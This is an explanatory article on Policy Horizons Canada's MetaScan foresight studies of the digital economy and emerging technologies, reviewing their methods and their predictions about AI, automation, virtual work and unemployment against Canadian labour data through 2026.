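# Policy Horizons Canada's MetaScan reports on emerging technologies and the digital economy

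## The federal foresight unit and how a MetaScan was made

Policy Horizons Canada is the Canadian federal government's foresight unit. Foresight here means the structured study of several plausible futures to prepare policy for surprises. Between 2011 and 2014, the unit began four broad foresight studies, which it called MetaScans. Two covered technology. *MetaScan 2* (2012) examined the digital economy, and *MetaScan Emerging Technologies* (2013), usually known as MetaScan 3, examined digital technologies, biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience. For both, a small team of civil servants studied how cheap artificial intelligence (AI), robots and other new tools could affect Canadian jobs and institutions over the following 10 to 15 years, most of which have now passed.

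### Origins and mandate

The unit began as the Policy Research Initiative, a group inside the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Sensemaking*, an outside assessment of how well Canadian governments plan ahead, dates the group's founding to 1997. In 2006 testimony published on openparliament.ca, an official told members of Parliament that the group was created because the government felt it had lost some of its capacity to develop policy, especially for the longer term. The group gave public servants a place to discuss slow-moving subjects such as population ageing, diversity and water management. It held conferences and published reports and a quarterly.

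By 2006 the Privy Council Office no longer saw this as part of its core work. The *Order Transferring from the Privy Council Office* (Justice Canada, 2006) moved the group to the federal employment department on 1 June, and 35 to 40 employees went with it. The government also created a board of deputy ministers, the civil servants who head departments, to guide the group's research. The official testified on 21 November that this research could go beyond the employment department's mandate (openparliament.ca, 2006).

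The unit lost its place at the centre of government but kept its staff. The transfer order and the testimony contradict the Sustainable Governance Indicators description of it as "more or less canceled in the mid-2000s". It had its present name by June 2011. *Policy makers research out to academia for new ideas on emerging national issues* (Research Money, 2011) described it as a small policy unit trying to bring university research closer to federal policy makers. According to the magazine Policy Options, it later moved back to the Privy Council Office and then back to the employment department.

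Deputy ministers seem to have overseen the unit throughout these moves, including during the MetaScan years. Policy Horizons Canada's *About Us* still lists a Deputy Minister Steering Committee, with one co-chair from the employment department and one from the Privy Council Office. This arrangement is useful for a unit that studies whole economies, because no single department is responsible for the questions it examines.

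The unit's mandate, as printed in the technology MetaScans, is to help anticipate policy challenges and opportunities, explore new ideas and experiment with methods in support of "resilient policy development". According to the disclaimer below it, the views in the unit's documents do not necessarily represent those of the Government of Canada or participating departments. A MetaScan is therefore an official publication but not government policy, and its statements about mass unemployment, for example, do not commit ministers to anything.

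### The four studies

The first report in the series, *MetaScan 2011*, was produced by Policy Horizons Canada with participating departments and examined four international forces shaping Canada's future. The unit expected the Canadian and world economies to look quite different in 10 or 15 years, and it listed six developments that would change them: the fragmentation of global value chains, new technologies, new processes such as co-creation and co-production, demographic change, demand for new measures of well-being, and new factors in competitiveness. The federal catalogue dates the report to 2012 and lists it at 16 pages. In *MetaScan 2*, the unit wrote that its earlier foresight work had covered geopolitical realignment, public debt, environmental pressure and the spread of power to more actors in society. These are probably the four forces in the 2011 report's title, though the unit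 did not name the earlier study.

The next two studies focused on technology, and the fourth on Asia. According to Policy Horizons Canada's *Policy Horizons work*, its list of archived studies, the unit ran MetaScan 4 between May and December 2014. The acknowledgements in Policy Horizons Canada's *The Future of Asia* record participants from more than 20 federal departments and agencies. These participants shared weak signals and edited one another's work on an online platform, and wrote four separate studies that fed into the overall report. Policy Horizons Canada (2015) dates the writing to between December 2014 and February 2015. Readers can easily confuse the report with Policy Horizons Canada's *The future of Asia* (2014), a different study that the unit prepared for a policy retreat with Australia.

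| Study | Subject | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| MetaScan 2011 | Four global forces shaping Canada's future | Copyright 2012 |
| MetaScan 2 | The digital economy and networked society | October 2012 on the cover, copyright 2013 |
| MetaScan 3 | Digital, bio, nano and neuroscience technologies | September 2013 on the cover, copyright 2014 |
| MetaScan 4 | The future of Asia | Study from May 2014, writing until February 2015 |

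MetaScan 3 appears under both 2013 and 2014 because it came out months after its cover date of September 2013. The latest dated items in its reference list are from the end of August 2013, so the cover date is a good guide to what the team knew. The web edition, Policy Horizons Canada's *MetaScan 3* (2014), is dated 1 March 2014, and the federal catalogue listed Policy Horizons Canada's *MetaScan 3* (2013) on 17 April 2014. MetaScan 2 has a similar gap, with a cover date of October 2012 and a link in the PDF to a *Guardian* article from 5 February 2013.

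### The six steps

Policy Horizons Canada printed a one-page chart of its method at the back of MetaScan 2 and repeated it almost word for word in MetaScan 3. The chart has six steps: assumptions, scanning, system mapping, change drivers, scenarios and products. The unit's manual, *Introduction to Foresight* (2016), explains a slightly later version of the method more fully. It is based on work guided by Peter Padbury, who also led the teams behind both technology MetaScans.

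The team starts with interviews and reading, which it uses to write a first description of the problem and a list of "current assumptions", meaning beliefs that people rarely state but that are implicit in policy documents and public debate. In the 2016 version, the team then sets the list aside until near the end.

Scanning comes next. By the manual's estimate, scanning and interviews together take half the time of a study. The team looks for weak signals, which are early signs that a change may be under way, before it shows in trends or statistics. Frontline workers and early adopters often know of such changes while policy analysts are focused on other things. The team develops the signals that look most disruptive into what the unit calls insights. It also assesses known trends and adds to the list of assumptions.

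In the third step, the team maps the main elements of the system under study and the relationships between them. Under the manual's method, each participant and invited expert first draws their own picture of how the system works, which may be a simple flow chart or a complex set of causal loops. The group then tries to agree on one map. A map helps because people can hold only five to seven things in mind at once, and they argue more usefully about a drawing they can point to.

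The team uses the map to choose among its insights. Those that could disrupt at least one element become change drivers, which Policy Horizons Canada defined in MetaScan 2 as "developments that cause a significant alteration in the system under study". Cheap AI is an example. For each driver, the team sketches an influence map of second-order and third-order consequences. For instance, a technology might remove a task, which lowers some wages and in turn reduces tax revenue. The team also takes a first look at how the drivers affect one another.

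The team next writes several scenarios, which are short descriptions of different kinds of plausible futures. According to the manual, the team picks a basic storyline, uses it to deduce the state of each driver, and uses the drivers to deduce the state of each element on the map. Participants then imagine living in each future with today's laws and institutions still in place. Where those would fail, the team has found a policy challenge, the manual's term for a problem that existing rules and organisations might be unprepared for or unable to handle. The team also tests the assumptions from the first step against each scenario.

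The last step, products, yields policy challenges, emerging issues, key uncertainties, gaps in data, and "credible assumptions", the beliefs that still look sound after the testing. The unit favoured assumptions as a format because, according to the manual, senior managers have no time for a 50-page report.

The amount of outside expertise used in these steps varied. For MetaScan 3, the unit interviewed more than 90 experts. MetaScan 2 drew on studies and exercises from November 2011 to August 2012, at least one of which was on a different subject. Policy Horizons Canada's *Driving Policy on a Shifting Terrain* (2012) covered the tools that governments and others use to bring about change, and for it the unit interviewed 30 experts and held workshops with more than 20 officials from 12 departments. According to the manual, outside participants can seldom spare the time for a whole study,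 so a core team does most of the work. MetaScan 2 lists three people as its team, with help from the rest of the staff, and they decided which signals mattered.

### An example: are service jobs safe?

A table near the end of MetaScan 2 lists common assumptions of 2012 beside their replacements. One of the old assumptions is that service jobs are safe because closeness to the client matters. On this view, a factory can move to another country, but a nurse, teacher or shop assistant has to be where the customers are.

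Policy Horizons Canada published the old belief and the new one without the reasoning between them, but the rest of the study shows roughly how the argument went. Two kinds of driver undermine the old belief in different ways. Virtual telepresence, which lets people feel present in a distant place, weakens the claim that closeness matters, because a worker abroad can serve a client in Toronto. AI, sensors, data analytics and robots remove the need for a worker even where closeness still matters, as when a robot cooks in the client's own kitchen.

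The team then tested the belief against four scenarios set in 2025, and it held up poorly. In one, Canadians get health diagnoses at home from Google and take courses that the company builds with AI. In another, a third of Canadians work online for foreign firms, and a similar number of foreigners work online for Canadian ones. The team replaced the belief with the view that cheap AI, sensors, data analytics and robots may dramatically change or eliminate both low-end and high-end service jobs. It added that the changes would probably come faster than people expected, and that the new service jobs might not be in Canada.

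The reasoning is strong in one respect, because the old belief rested on a single reason and the team found two independent ways that reason could fail. Including high-end work also matters, because a reader in 2012 could easily have supposed that automation was a problem only for cashiers. But the test was weaker than it looks, because digital technology spreads quickly in all four scenarios, and none describes a 2025 in which AI disappoints or clients insist on a human being. A belief that depends on technology staying limited could hardly survive such a test. The credible assumption is robust across the futures the team chose to write, but was not shown to be robust across plausible futures more generally.

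### What can be checked

The unit distinguished foresight from forecasting. According to the manual, a forecaster extrapolates from past data to the most likely future, often with upper and lower limits. Foresight practitioners explore several futures and look for strategies that would work in all of them. MetaScan 3 warns that "any, or none, of the scenarios may play out", and MetaScan 2 has a similar warning.

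This makes the studies hard to score. A good forecast names an event, a date and preferably a probability, so it can be checked against what happens. The scenarios have no probabilities, and they range so widely, from a decade-long recession to global prosperity, that some part of the set will resemble the real world. Many of the other statements say only that something "could" or "may" happen. The statement that service jobs "may" change or disappear, for example, can't be refuted by either outcome. A scenario can be useful without coming true if it leads a department to prepare for something it had ignored, but testing that would require knowing what the department would have done otherwise.

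Despite the disclaimer, the reports contain some plain predictions with dates. In MetaScan 2 the team wrote that 3D printing "will be in many homes" later in the coming decade. It also labelled one of the four scenarios, "The Scramble 2025", as "the expected future", which comes close to a forecast. The assumptions can also be checked, at least where the team specified a direction or a speed. For example, it wrote that service work would probably change faster than expected.

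The method is meant to find what others overlook, so omissions may be the fairest test of it. The interview list for MetaScan 3 has 33 names under neuroscience, artificial intelligence and robotics. It doesn't include Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto or Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, whose work on neural networks became the basis of the AI systems now in use. Their absence proves little by itself, since the team also read widely, but it is a reason to look closely at how the reports covered machine learning.

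## MetaScan 2, 2012: the digital economy and work across borders

MetaScan 2 is a 26-page study of how five digital technologies could change Canada's economy, society and government by about 2025. It grew out of Policy Horizons Canada's foresight work in 2011 and 2012. One earlier study, *The Next Economy*, described a future economy that would be increasingly automated, globally integrated, highly networked and oriented towards services. Another, *Driving Policy on a Shifting Terrain*, examined how the setting for policy making was changing as issues became more complex. Digital technology was a major influence in all this work, so Policy Horizons Canada studied it separately.

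The interviews and workshops behind MetaScan 2 came from projects with broader subjects. The report's reference list has 16 items, including several newspaper and magazine articles. At least four of the 16 are about 3D printing, and none has artificial intelligence in its title.

### The five technologies

MetaScan 2 identified five change drivers: virtual telepresence, data analytics with sensors, AI, 3D printing and robots. It expected telepresence to improve through virtual reality glasses, sunglasses with built-in displays, and gloves that transmit touch. Sensors in shoes, toilets, refrigerators and cars would stream data about people's health or the location of goods, which analysts would combine with other data. 3D printers, which make objects on demand from a digital file, were already producing furniture, prostheses and aircraft parts. Robots were doing experimental work in stock-taking,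 housework and elder care. The report said later robots could perform surgery, cook and drive, and expected businesses to buy them first and households to follow as prices fell.

The team defined AI by its ability to reason, plan, learn, communicate, perceive, and move and handle objects. It pointed out that AI was already widely used, citing Apple's Siri for speech recognition, Google Goggles for image search, Facebook's face recognition, NASA's rovers and automated stock trading.

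The Policy Horizons team wrote that AI tends to enter existing systems quickly because it is software, arriving as a new feature that often costs little extra. A factory owner has to decide to buy a robot, but a phone owner may get AI with the next update. The team also wrote that AI adds abilities in "significant steps", when a technology becomes good enough to be useful. A dictation program that gets one word in five wrong is of little use, for instance, but it can go into every phone once it gets only one in fifty wrong. Years of gradual improvement can therefore go unnoticed until a product suddenly becomes common, leaving governments little time to react.

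This is a good account of how AI spreads, but the team had a narrower idea of what it would do. Its table of emerging uses includes recognising objects, mapping the insides of buildings, modelling emotions, translating live events and giving "seamless and friendly responses". Most of these are ways of perceiving or presenting information. None involves writing prose or computer programs, even though the team expected digital technology to affect professional work.

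### Four versions of 2025

In The Scramble 2025, the future the team expected, growth is slow and debt lingers in much of the West. Brazil, Russia, India and China account for more of the world economy than the G7 countries, and half the world's population takes part in the digital economy. Canadian firms can't find enough skilled workers, so some hire people online in other countries at half the cost. Canada keeps a healthy trade balance by exporting natural resources, including advanced materials for 3D printers.

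The team labelled Global Consolidation 2025 "incremental decline". In this scenario, the world has been in recession for a decade, and some large firms use digital technology to produce more with fewer workers. Unemployment and part-time work grow. Tax revenue falls, and Canada contracts out public services to cheaper foreign firms and to foreign governments. Google trains people and certifies their skills through ten-minute videos funded by advertising.

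The Digital Economy Arrives 2025 ("incremental progress") is the prosperous scenario. In it, people's running shoes and toilets monitor their health, which lowers their insurance costs. A third of Canadians are virtual workers, who work online for foreign employers or clients, often on short contracts. Governments are negotiating agreements on benefits for people who work briefly in many countries.

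Leap-Frogging to the Co-Creation Economy 2025 ("transformation") begins with high and persistent unemployment in many countries, caused by rapid technological change. The growth of virtual work has also narrowed the wage gap between rich and poor countries. Families make ends meet by producing and sharing things with others. By 2025 this has grown into a new kind of economy alongside the traditional and digital ones, in which long chains of people produce and exchange goods without money.

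People work across borders in all four scenarios, but the effects on Canadians differ greatly. In the prosperous scenario, a third of Canadians work for foreign firms, and lower pay is not mentioned. In Leap-Frogging, the same kind of work pulls wages down and "it was hard for many families". MetaScan 2 does not explain why the outcomes differ.

### How virtual work could lower Canadian wages

The argument about wages starts with manufacturing. If a printer in or near the customer's home makes the final product, every earlier stage, including design and marketing, consists of information. The team called this an all-digital supply chain and concluded that its workers could live anywhere in the world. A furniture designer in Halifax could sell to a customer in France, but could also face competition from a designer in Manila.

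Employers would also need a way to find and supervise people they never meet. In 2012, websites such as Freelancer.com and Elance were already matching clients with workers across borders and helping clients monitor tasks. Contracts might last only a few hours.

Once clients can hire from anywhere, similar work should come to cost about the same everywhere. Suppose a Canadian charges $40 an hour for work that an equally skilled person abroad will do for $20. Clients who care mostly about price will hire abroad, raising pay there and lowering it in Canada until the gap is no bigger than the extra amount clients will pay for someone local. The team expected pay for virtual work to move towards a global level in roughly this way, so workers in poorer countries could gain while Canadians lost. If virtual work became a significant share of the economy, it would also affect the wages of people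 who don't work online, presumably because Canadians who lost online work would compete for local jobs. The team thought the best protection was skills or knowledge that let a worker add value in unique ways.

The reasoning is sound where the work is similar and hiring abroad is easy. But language, time zones, tax rules and trust can all preserve the pay gap between countries, and a lot of work is hard to divide into tasks that a stranger could do. MetaScan 2 did not estimate how much Canadian work met these conditions, so a reader in 2012 could not tell whether to expect lower pay for some web designers or for half of Canadian workers.

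The team gave more attention to the legal problems. Citing a 2010 article by Cherry on the global dimensions of virtual work, it noted that the parties to a contract may not know which country's minimum wage applies. It asked whether Canadian firms would have to offer foreign virtual workers a share of benefits such as the Canada Pension Plan. It also suggested that immigration might matter less if people could work for Canadian firms without moving.

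### Technology-driven unemployment

The team also expected machines to take over work directly. Software was becoming able to understand speech, recognise patterns and detect textures, leaving fewer tasks that only people could do. Firms would produce more, often with fewer workers. An "unknown but growing number" of Canadians at both ends of the skill range would lose steady jobs and find only part-time, intermittent or seasonal work. Those without digital skills would have the most trouble finding new jobs, and income inequality would probably rise.

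This argument owes much to *Race Against the Machine* (2011), an e-book in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued that digital technology was advancing faster than many workers and organisations could adapt. The team quoted their main advice, to compete alongside machines instead of against them, but saw two problems with it. The necessary technical and design skills were in short supply, and the growing industries had high productivity "but few jobs". Learning the new tools may help a worker get one of those jobs without increasing the number available.

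Economists usually reply to such predictions that higher productivity lowers prices and raises some people's incomes, and that people spend the extra money on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. The team acknowledged "many counteracting factors" without naming or weighing them. Its argument explains well how technology could eliminate particular jobs, but it does not establish that total employment would fall.

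MetaScan 2 also treats virtual work and automation as separate pressures, although they can affect the same jobs. Software can often learn to do the work that a client can send abroad as a file. If AI does the job for less than the designer in Manila charges, wages don't converge, because both designers lose the contract.

### Education, free goods and government

MetaScan 2 has nine questions that begin "are we ready", and the remaining ones deal mostly with institutions. On manufacturing, the team wondered how safety regulators would cope if almost anyone could modify a digital file and print a new product. On education, it doubted that university courses would meet the needs of working adults. It suggested short online lessons with direct testing, and thought reputation scores on sites like eBay might offer ideas for certifying skills quickly.

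Digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, and customers expect them to be free or nearly free. As a warning, MetaScan 2 cited newspaper advertising revenue, which had fallen to a 60-year low in 2011. It expected education to go through the same change soon, and health care and manufacturing later. New firms' business models might stay competitive for only a few years, so their employees would need to retrain often.

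Three questions concern government. The team thought that officials could use online tools to develop policy with citizens and businesses, but worried that vocal special interests would dominate. Departments would need to work together more, but each still had its own chain of authority and accountability. Data analytics might help governments identify what people need before they ask for it, and the team asked who should run such services and how to protect personal data.

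### The revised assumptions

The study ends with seven common beliefs of 2012 and a replacement for each, including one about service jobs. Many people assumed that Canada's economy would look much the same, "only a little poorer", but the team thought it could look quite different by 2025. Manufacturing was expected to keep declining, but the team thought 3D printing could bring some of it back. Prosperity might come to depend on uniquely skilled individuals as well as on firms, since firms would increasingly be temporary networks that hired people as needed.

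MetaScan 2 challenged the common belief that Canada would suffer labour shortages and that immigration would be a large part of the solution. It said Canada "may not suffer a labour shortage" because virtual workers abroad could fill jobs at all skill levels and baby boomers might retire later. New technology, new skills and better-timed training could also let the existing workforce produce more.

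The revised assumption does not fit easily with other parts of the study. In the summary, the team expected global competition for skilled workers to intensify as rich countries aged. In The Scramble, Canadian firms face shortages, and some cope by using foreign virtual workers. The assumption makes most sense as a claim that Canada could manage shortages without bringing as many people into the country.

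### Unemployment since 2012

Canada's unemployment rate fell to an all-time low of 5.3% in 2022, according to *Job vacancies after the peak* (Boulanger, Bridekirk and Kim, 2026). A decade after the study, progress in the five technologies had not led to mass unemployment.

Conditions have worsened since then. According to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026), the unemployment rate was 6.4% that month and 13.4% among people aged 15 to 24. The overall rate fell 0.3 percentage points from October, but this was because fewer people were looking for work.

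Graduates have done worse than the old belief that professional jobs are safe would suggest. Boulanger and colleagues found that between the second quarters of 2022 and 2025, the number of unemployed people with at least a bachelor's degree rose by 66%, compared with 40% for those with a high school diploma or less. Vacancies for graduates fell by 48% in professional, scientific and technical services, but only 5% in health care.

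That pattern is consistent with software replacing office work, but there are other explanations. Boulanger and colleagues link the fall in vacancies to population growth, interest rates, global shocks and trade uncertainty with the United States, and do not mention AI. The unemployment rate counts everyone who is out of work and looking, whatever the reason, so it can't show how much technology contributed.

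### Labour shortages since 2012

Canada did have a severe labour shortage just before the scenario year. Job vacancies averaged 942,600 in 2022, compared with about 540,000 in 2019, and were already well above the 2019 level for most of 2021. According to Boulanger and colleagues, there were only 0.8 unemployed people with a high school diploma or less for every vacancy at that level of education in the second quarter of 2022.

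Virtual workers could have filled few of these vacancies. Jobs that required no more than a high school diploma made up over 60% of vacancies at the peak, and about 150,000 of these were in accommodation and food services. Statistics Canada's *Working from home in Canada* estimates that only 5.6% of jobs in that sector can be done from home, against 39% of all Canadian jobs. The team had described a remedy for a shortage of programmers and designers, but Canada mostly lacked cooks, shop assistants and labourers.

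By 2025 the shortage was largely over. Statistics Canada (2025) found that vacancies in the second quarter of that year were the lowest since early 2018. The vacancy rate, the share of all positions that are empty, fell from a record 5.6% in the second quarter of 2022 to 2.8% at the end of 2025, according to Statistics Canada (2026), which also reported a small increase in early 2026, the first quarterly increase since the peak. Vacancies rose to 528,100 in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026).

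The team's assumption therefore looks right for 2025 and wrong for 2021 to 2023, and it is hard to judge overall because it had no date. The reasons behind it held up less well. Boulanger and colleagues list population growth, but not virtual work, among the changes that accompanied the fall in vacancies. To the extent that newcomers drove that growth, the old belief about immigration may have been closer to the truth. Comparisons with 2012 are difficult because the comparable vacancy data begin in 2015.

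### Working for employers abroad

The official figures for virtual work are far below those in The Digital Economy Arrives. Statistics Canada found that 87,000 employees in Canada worked from home and reported to a worksite in another country in June 2022. They made up about 2.6% of employees who worked from home and well under 1% of all workers. About twice as many, 179,000, reported to a worksite in another province.

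Working from home became much more common during the pandemic but has since declined. In May 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Work location for employed Canadians for the month of May*, 11.4% of employed Canadians worked only at home and 9.8% partly at home. Even if all of them had worked for foreign firms, they would have made up about a fifth of the workforce, not a third. The team was right that the technology would make remote work practical, but most people used it to work for an employer in their own province.

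The limited evidence on pay also complicates the wage argument. *Working from home for an employer located in another province or territory* (2022), a Statistics Canada article, gives average earnings of $101,300 in 2016 for people who worked this way, compared with $66,900 for other teleworkers. Differences in broad occupation explained at most a fifth of the gap. These employers were all in Canada, so the figures don't test competition with lower-wage countries. But they suggest that firms first hired remotely to get valuable specialists, which fits the team's advice about unique skills better than its warning about falling wages.

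There are no good official figures for much of what the team had in mind. The 2022 article lists the number of Canadians working from home for employers abroad as an open question, and the June 2022 count of 87,000 is only a partial answer. It covers employees, not self-employed people who find foreign clients through websites like Freelancer.com. It also leaves out foreigners who work online for Canadian firms, who were supposed to fill Canada's vacancies.

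## MetaScan 3, 2013: artificial intelligence, robots and three other technologies

MetaScan 3 added biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience to the digital technologies covered in the 2012 study. It examined how the four groups could disrupt Canada's economy and society over the following 10 to 15 years. Policy Horizons considered synthetic biology, the engineering of new biological systems from standard genetic parts, to be the technology with the greatest potential for surprise.

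Policy Horizons Canada interviewed more than 90 experts and examined ten areas: manufacturing, services, natural resources, agriculture, energy, transportation, medicine, security, the home and work. For each area, it published a description of possible changes, questions for policy makers and a short story about an ordinary person living with the new technology.

MetaScan 3 lists the AI and robotics experts interviewed together with neuroscientists, and many of the people on the list are brain researchers or doctors. The AI and robotics specialists include Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia and Goldie Nejat of the University of Toronto, who designs robots to assist people. The list does not include Hinton, Bengio or Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The report's main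 text does not mention neural networks.

### What the team thought AI and robots could do

MetaScan 3 uses almost the same definition of AI as MetaScan 2 but adds an assessment of the field. It describes AI in 2013 as "task-specific", meaning that a program that recognised faces, for example, could not also plan a route. The next step would be for computers to learn general knowledge, so that they could work in new situations or respond better to a user's circumstances and mood.

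MetaScan 3 was right about the direction of AI. A single model can now write, translate and program, tasks that each needed a separate system in 2013. But the team gave no date for this change and did not explain how it might happen. It also described digital technology as the most mature of the four groups and expected the bigger surprises to come from biology and neuroscience. A reader could reasonably have concluded that AI would matter mainly because existing tools would spread.

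MetaScan 3 said that robot hardware was improving quickly and that software was the main obstacle. A mechanical hand is of little use on a strawberry farm, for instance, without a program that can find the ripe fruit. Better AI would therefore make robots more capable. AI software has since improved greatly, but robots that cook at home are still rare. Hardware, cost and the difficulty of physical work probably mattered more than Policy Horizons expected.

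### Services, work, vehicles and surveillance

Services employed 78% of Canada's workforce in 2012, so changes there would affect the most people. The team expected AI to tailor services to each customer based on their earlier choices. Each pupil might have a personal AI teacher, with human teachers overseeing the teaching. A visit to a doctor or lawyer would probably start with an online screening interview, and the visit might be online too. The team also imagined a company in which AI provides all the services, and asked whether large firms would automate local services around the world.

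MetaScan 3 predicted that AI would take over the routine part of many jobs and leave people the exceptions. An insurance clerk, for example, might stop processing ordinary claims and handle only disputed ones. The report also predicted that AI would increase demand for professional and other non-routine skills. This is hard to reconcile with its warning that technology could displace workers in high-skilled services as well as low-skilled ones. The prediction also depends on AI remaining poor at non-routine work, but AI models now do a good deal of writing, programming and analysis.

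MetaScan 3 was more cautious about cars. It expected driver assistance to become standard and most vehicles to exchange data with one another and with traffic systems, but it did not expect every vehicle to drive itself. It also expected automated convoys to make trucking cheaper and drones to carry small packages. If a self-driving car crashed, someone would have to decide whether the manufacturer, the designer of its AI or the owner was to blame.

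MetaScan 3 also predicted "the end of public anonymity". AI would identify people by their faces and the way they walk. It could infer the habits of people who carried no devices by studying those who did. In one of the stories, the posters in a cafeteria are cameras that track what customers like, and a student warns a newcomer not to smile at them. In another, small drones look for suspicious behaviour in a city. A woman summons two of them when a man walks behind her in a park, and he turns away. The man may have done nothing wrong, but the story ends with the woman feeling safe and doesn't address what happens when the system makes a mistake.

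### More output with fewer workers

The central economic claim of MetaScan 3 is that the new technologies would increase productivity "but with fewer workers". The team concluded that the next decade could bring jobless growth, in which the economy expands without adding jobs.

MetaScan 3 was less certain about services. It expected new jobs in health care, care for older people, business services and culture, but left open whether technology would reduce or increase the total number of service jobs. That depends largely on how much more of a service people buy when it becomes cheaper or quicker. If AI lets ten doctors see twice as many patients, a clinic can keep all ten and treat twice as many people, or treat the same number with five. MetaScan 3 did not estimate which was more likely in any industry.

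The team also worried that fewer jobs could mean fewer taxpayers and less money for income support. This would be a serious problem for a government that relied on taxing wages. But in the team's account, output rises, so the income still exists and more of it presumably goes to the technology's owners. The government could tax that income instead, an option the team did not discuss.

### A new social contract

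Like MetaScan 2, MetaScan 3 expected more part-time work and short contracts. It described a 20th-century social contract in which governments, businesses and employed workers all contributed to social programs. Freelancers and many short-term workers were outside it. The report noted that well-paid creative workers and poorly paid temporary workers had similar needs, so the same reforms might help both.

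MetaScan 3 suggested that workers could organise support themselves. Its example was the Freelancers Union in the United States, which offered its members health insurance and other low-cost services. The idea appealed partly because the team thought major new government programs were unlikely while budgets were tight.

The team nevertheless listed several larger programs without choosing among them. One was a basic income, an unconditional payment that covers basic needs. Another was a guaranteed minimum income, which makes up the difference between what a person earns and a set level. The team also listed a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes through the tax system, and a guaranteed job. It thought that Denmark's "flexicurity" might deserve further study. Under this system, employers can hire and fire easily, and a general safety net supports people who lose their jobs.

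A more unusual proposal was to use AI and data analytics to customise income support. The software would help officials distinguish "freeloaders" from people who were working online or learning new skills, and it might reduce bureaucracy at three levels of government. The proposal conflicts with basic income, which people receive whether or not they work. Customising support this way would also require the government to collect a lot of information about how recipients spend their time, and the loss of privacy was one of the team's main concerns.

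### Privacy, inequality and slow regulation

Cheap sensors were the main reason for that concern. The team thought that by 2028 a device as capable as a 2013 smartphone could cost as little as $2 to make. Most people would then carry at least one device that recorded sound and location, and AI would interpret the data. The team also saw large benefits. For example, if patients shared their health data anonymously, researchers could combine it with genetic information to study how diseases develop. The team asked how governments should balance such benefits against privacy but did not propose an answer.

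The team expected the gap between rich and poor to grow, and thought low-skilled workers would probably be worse off. Powerful AI and supercomputers would give the people who had them an overwhelming advantage in financial markets. New treatments could help injured and disabled people, but high prices might keep many from getting them. People who could afford brain stimulation or genetic selection might gain mental abilities that others lacked.

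Regulators would struggle partly because new products often fit none of their existing categories. The team's example was a brain-stimulation device sold directly to consumers, which a regulator might treat as a medical device, a substance or an ordinary consumer product. Technology could also change faster than governments could revise their rules, and its risks could cross borders. The team asked whether an international body should set common standards. It raised these issues about all four groups of technologies, not about AI specifically.

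### Four scenarios for 2028

The four scenarios differ mainly in who directs technological change and how governments respond.

| Scenario | Who leads | What follows for workers |
|---|---|---|
| Following the Coast | Nobody: business, government and the public are all cautious | Low-skilled workers lose jobs, and global competition lowers the pay of skilled workers |
| Buffeted by the Winds | Business, with government support and a worried public | The number of jobs is static or shrinking, and Canadians compete online for low pay |
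| Charting a Course | Governments, business and others working together | Work is insecure, but a new social contract gives people time to learn new skills |
| Striking Out in New Directions | Global networks that share their innovations openly | Workers have to adapt constantly, with support from training and flexicurity |

Slow adoption of technology does not protect workers in these scenarios. In Following the Coast, Canada adopts technology slowly while Asian economies grow quickly. Many skilled Canadians leave or work online for foreign firms, and public infrastructure becomes outdated. In Buffeted by the Winds, adoption is rapid, and an imagined headline from 2028 reports that a retailer has replaced its truck fleet with autonomous vehicles, eliminating more than 2,000 jobs.

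MetaScan 3 includes a scenario with slow adoption, an improvement on MetaScan 2, in which digital technology spread quickly in every future. But work is insecure or unstable in all four new scenarios, and the main difference for workers is how much help they get. The team therefore never tested its policy ideas against a future in which permanent jobs became more common.

### Temporary work since 2012

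That future is closer to what happened. The team wrote that temporary jobs made up 13.6% of the labour force in 2012 and were growing three times as fast as traditional jobs. The Government of Canada's *Annex 1* defines a temporary job as one that has a set end date or ends when a particular project is complete, including seasonal and casual work.

The percentage is correct for employees, judging by Statistics Canada's *Employment index by job permanency, 1997 to 2018* and the 1997 totals in its *Indicators of growth in temporary and permanent employment*. It would be lower as a share of the whole labour force, which also includes self-employed and unemployed people.

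The claim about growth also had a basis. Between 1997 and 2012, the number of temporary employees rose by 57% and the number of permanent employees by 26%. The gap was proportionally wider in the recovery from the 2009 recession, when temporary employment grew by 14% and permanent employment by 4% between 2009 and 2012. But the trend ended at about the time the team was writing. Permanent employment grew slightly faster between 2011 and 2012, and from 2012 to 2018 it grew by 7%, compared with 4% for temporary employment.

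The temporary share has since fallen. It was 13.3% in 2018, according to HRD's *Canada's temporary workforce is growing*, and 11.3% in fiscal year 2024–25, according to Government of Canada figures. Annual totals in CEIC's *Canada Labour Force Survey*, which republishes Statistics Canada data, put it at 11.8% in 2025. Between 2012 and 2025, permanent employment grew more than three times as fast as temporary employment (about 27% compared with about 8%), the reverse of what the team had described.

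There are signs that temporary work became more common in 2026. According to Better Dwelling's *Most of Canada’s Employment Gains Are Temporary, 4x The Normal Share* (2026), temporary jobs accounted for 51% of the increase in employment over the year to August, and for 13.8% of all employment that month. Summer jobs raise the August share, and the CEIC figure for February 2026 is only 10.8%. The yearly increase is less affected by the season, but it covers just one year.

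Freelancing has not become the main form of work either. In November 2026, Canada had about 2.7 million self-employed people, according to Statistics Canada's *Employment by class of worker and industry, seasonally adjusted* (2026). They made up 12.9% of all workers, compared with 13.2% in 2022–23. The C.D. Howe Institute's *The Path from the Canada Investment Summit to a More Prosperous Canada* also puts the share at 12.9% for 2025, but notes a gradual decline in full-time work. Official counts like these usually classify people by their main job, so they can miss someone with a permanent job who does small online tasks in the evening.

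The decade of jobless growth that MetaScan 3 warned of did not happen. The number of employees rose by about 24% between 2012 and 2025, from roughly 14.7 million to 18.3 million. Population growth explains part of the increase, and the share of working-age people with a job has recently fallen, from 62.1% in 2023–24 to 60.5% in November 2026, according to the Government of Canada and Statistics Canada. This decline began about a decade after the warning.

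### The technology maps

MetaScan 3 gives few dates for particular AI technologies. To provide them, Policy Horizons Canada hired Michell Zappa of Envisioning Technology, a forecasting and design firm, to make six companion maps. One is *Neurotechnology and Cognitive Technologies*, and the others cover digital technology, health, agriculture, nanotechnology and energy. According to Envisioning's *Metascan of Technology Trends for Policy Horizons Canada* (2015), experts met in online sessions to choose the technologies and score their likely timing and impact. The firm based this process on the Delphi method, in which experts typically give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

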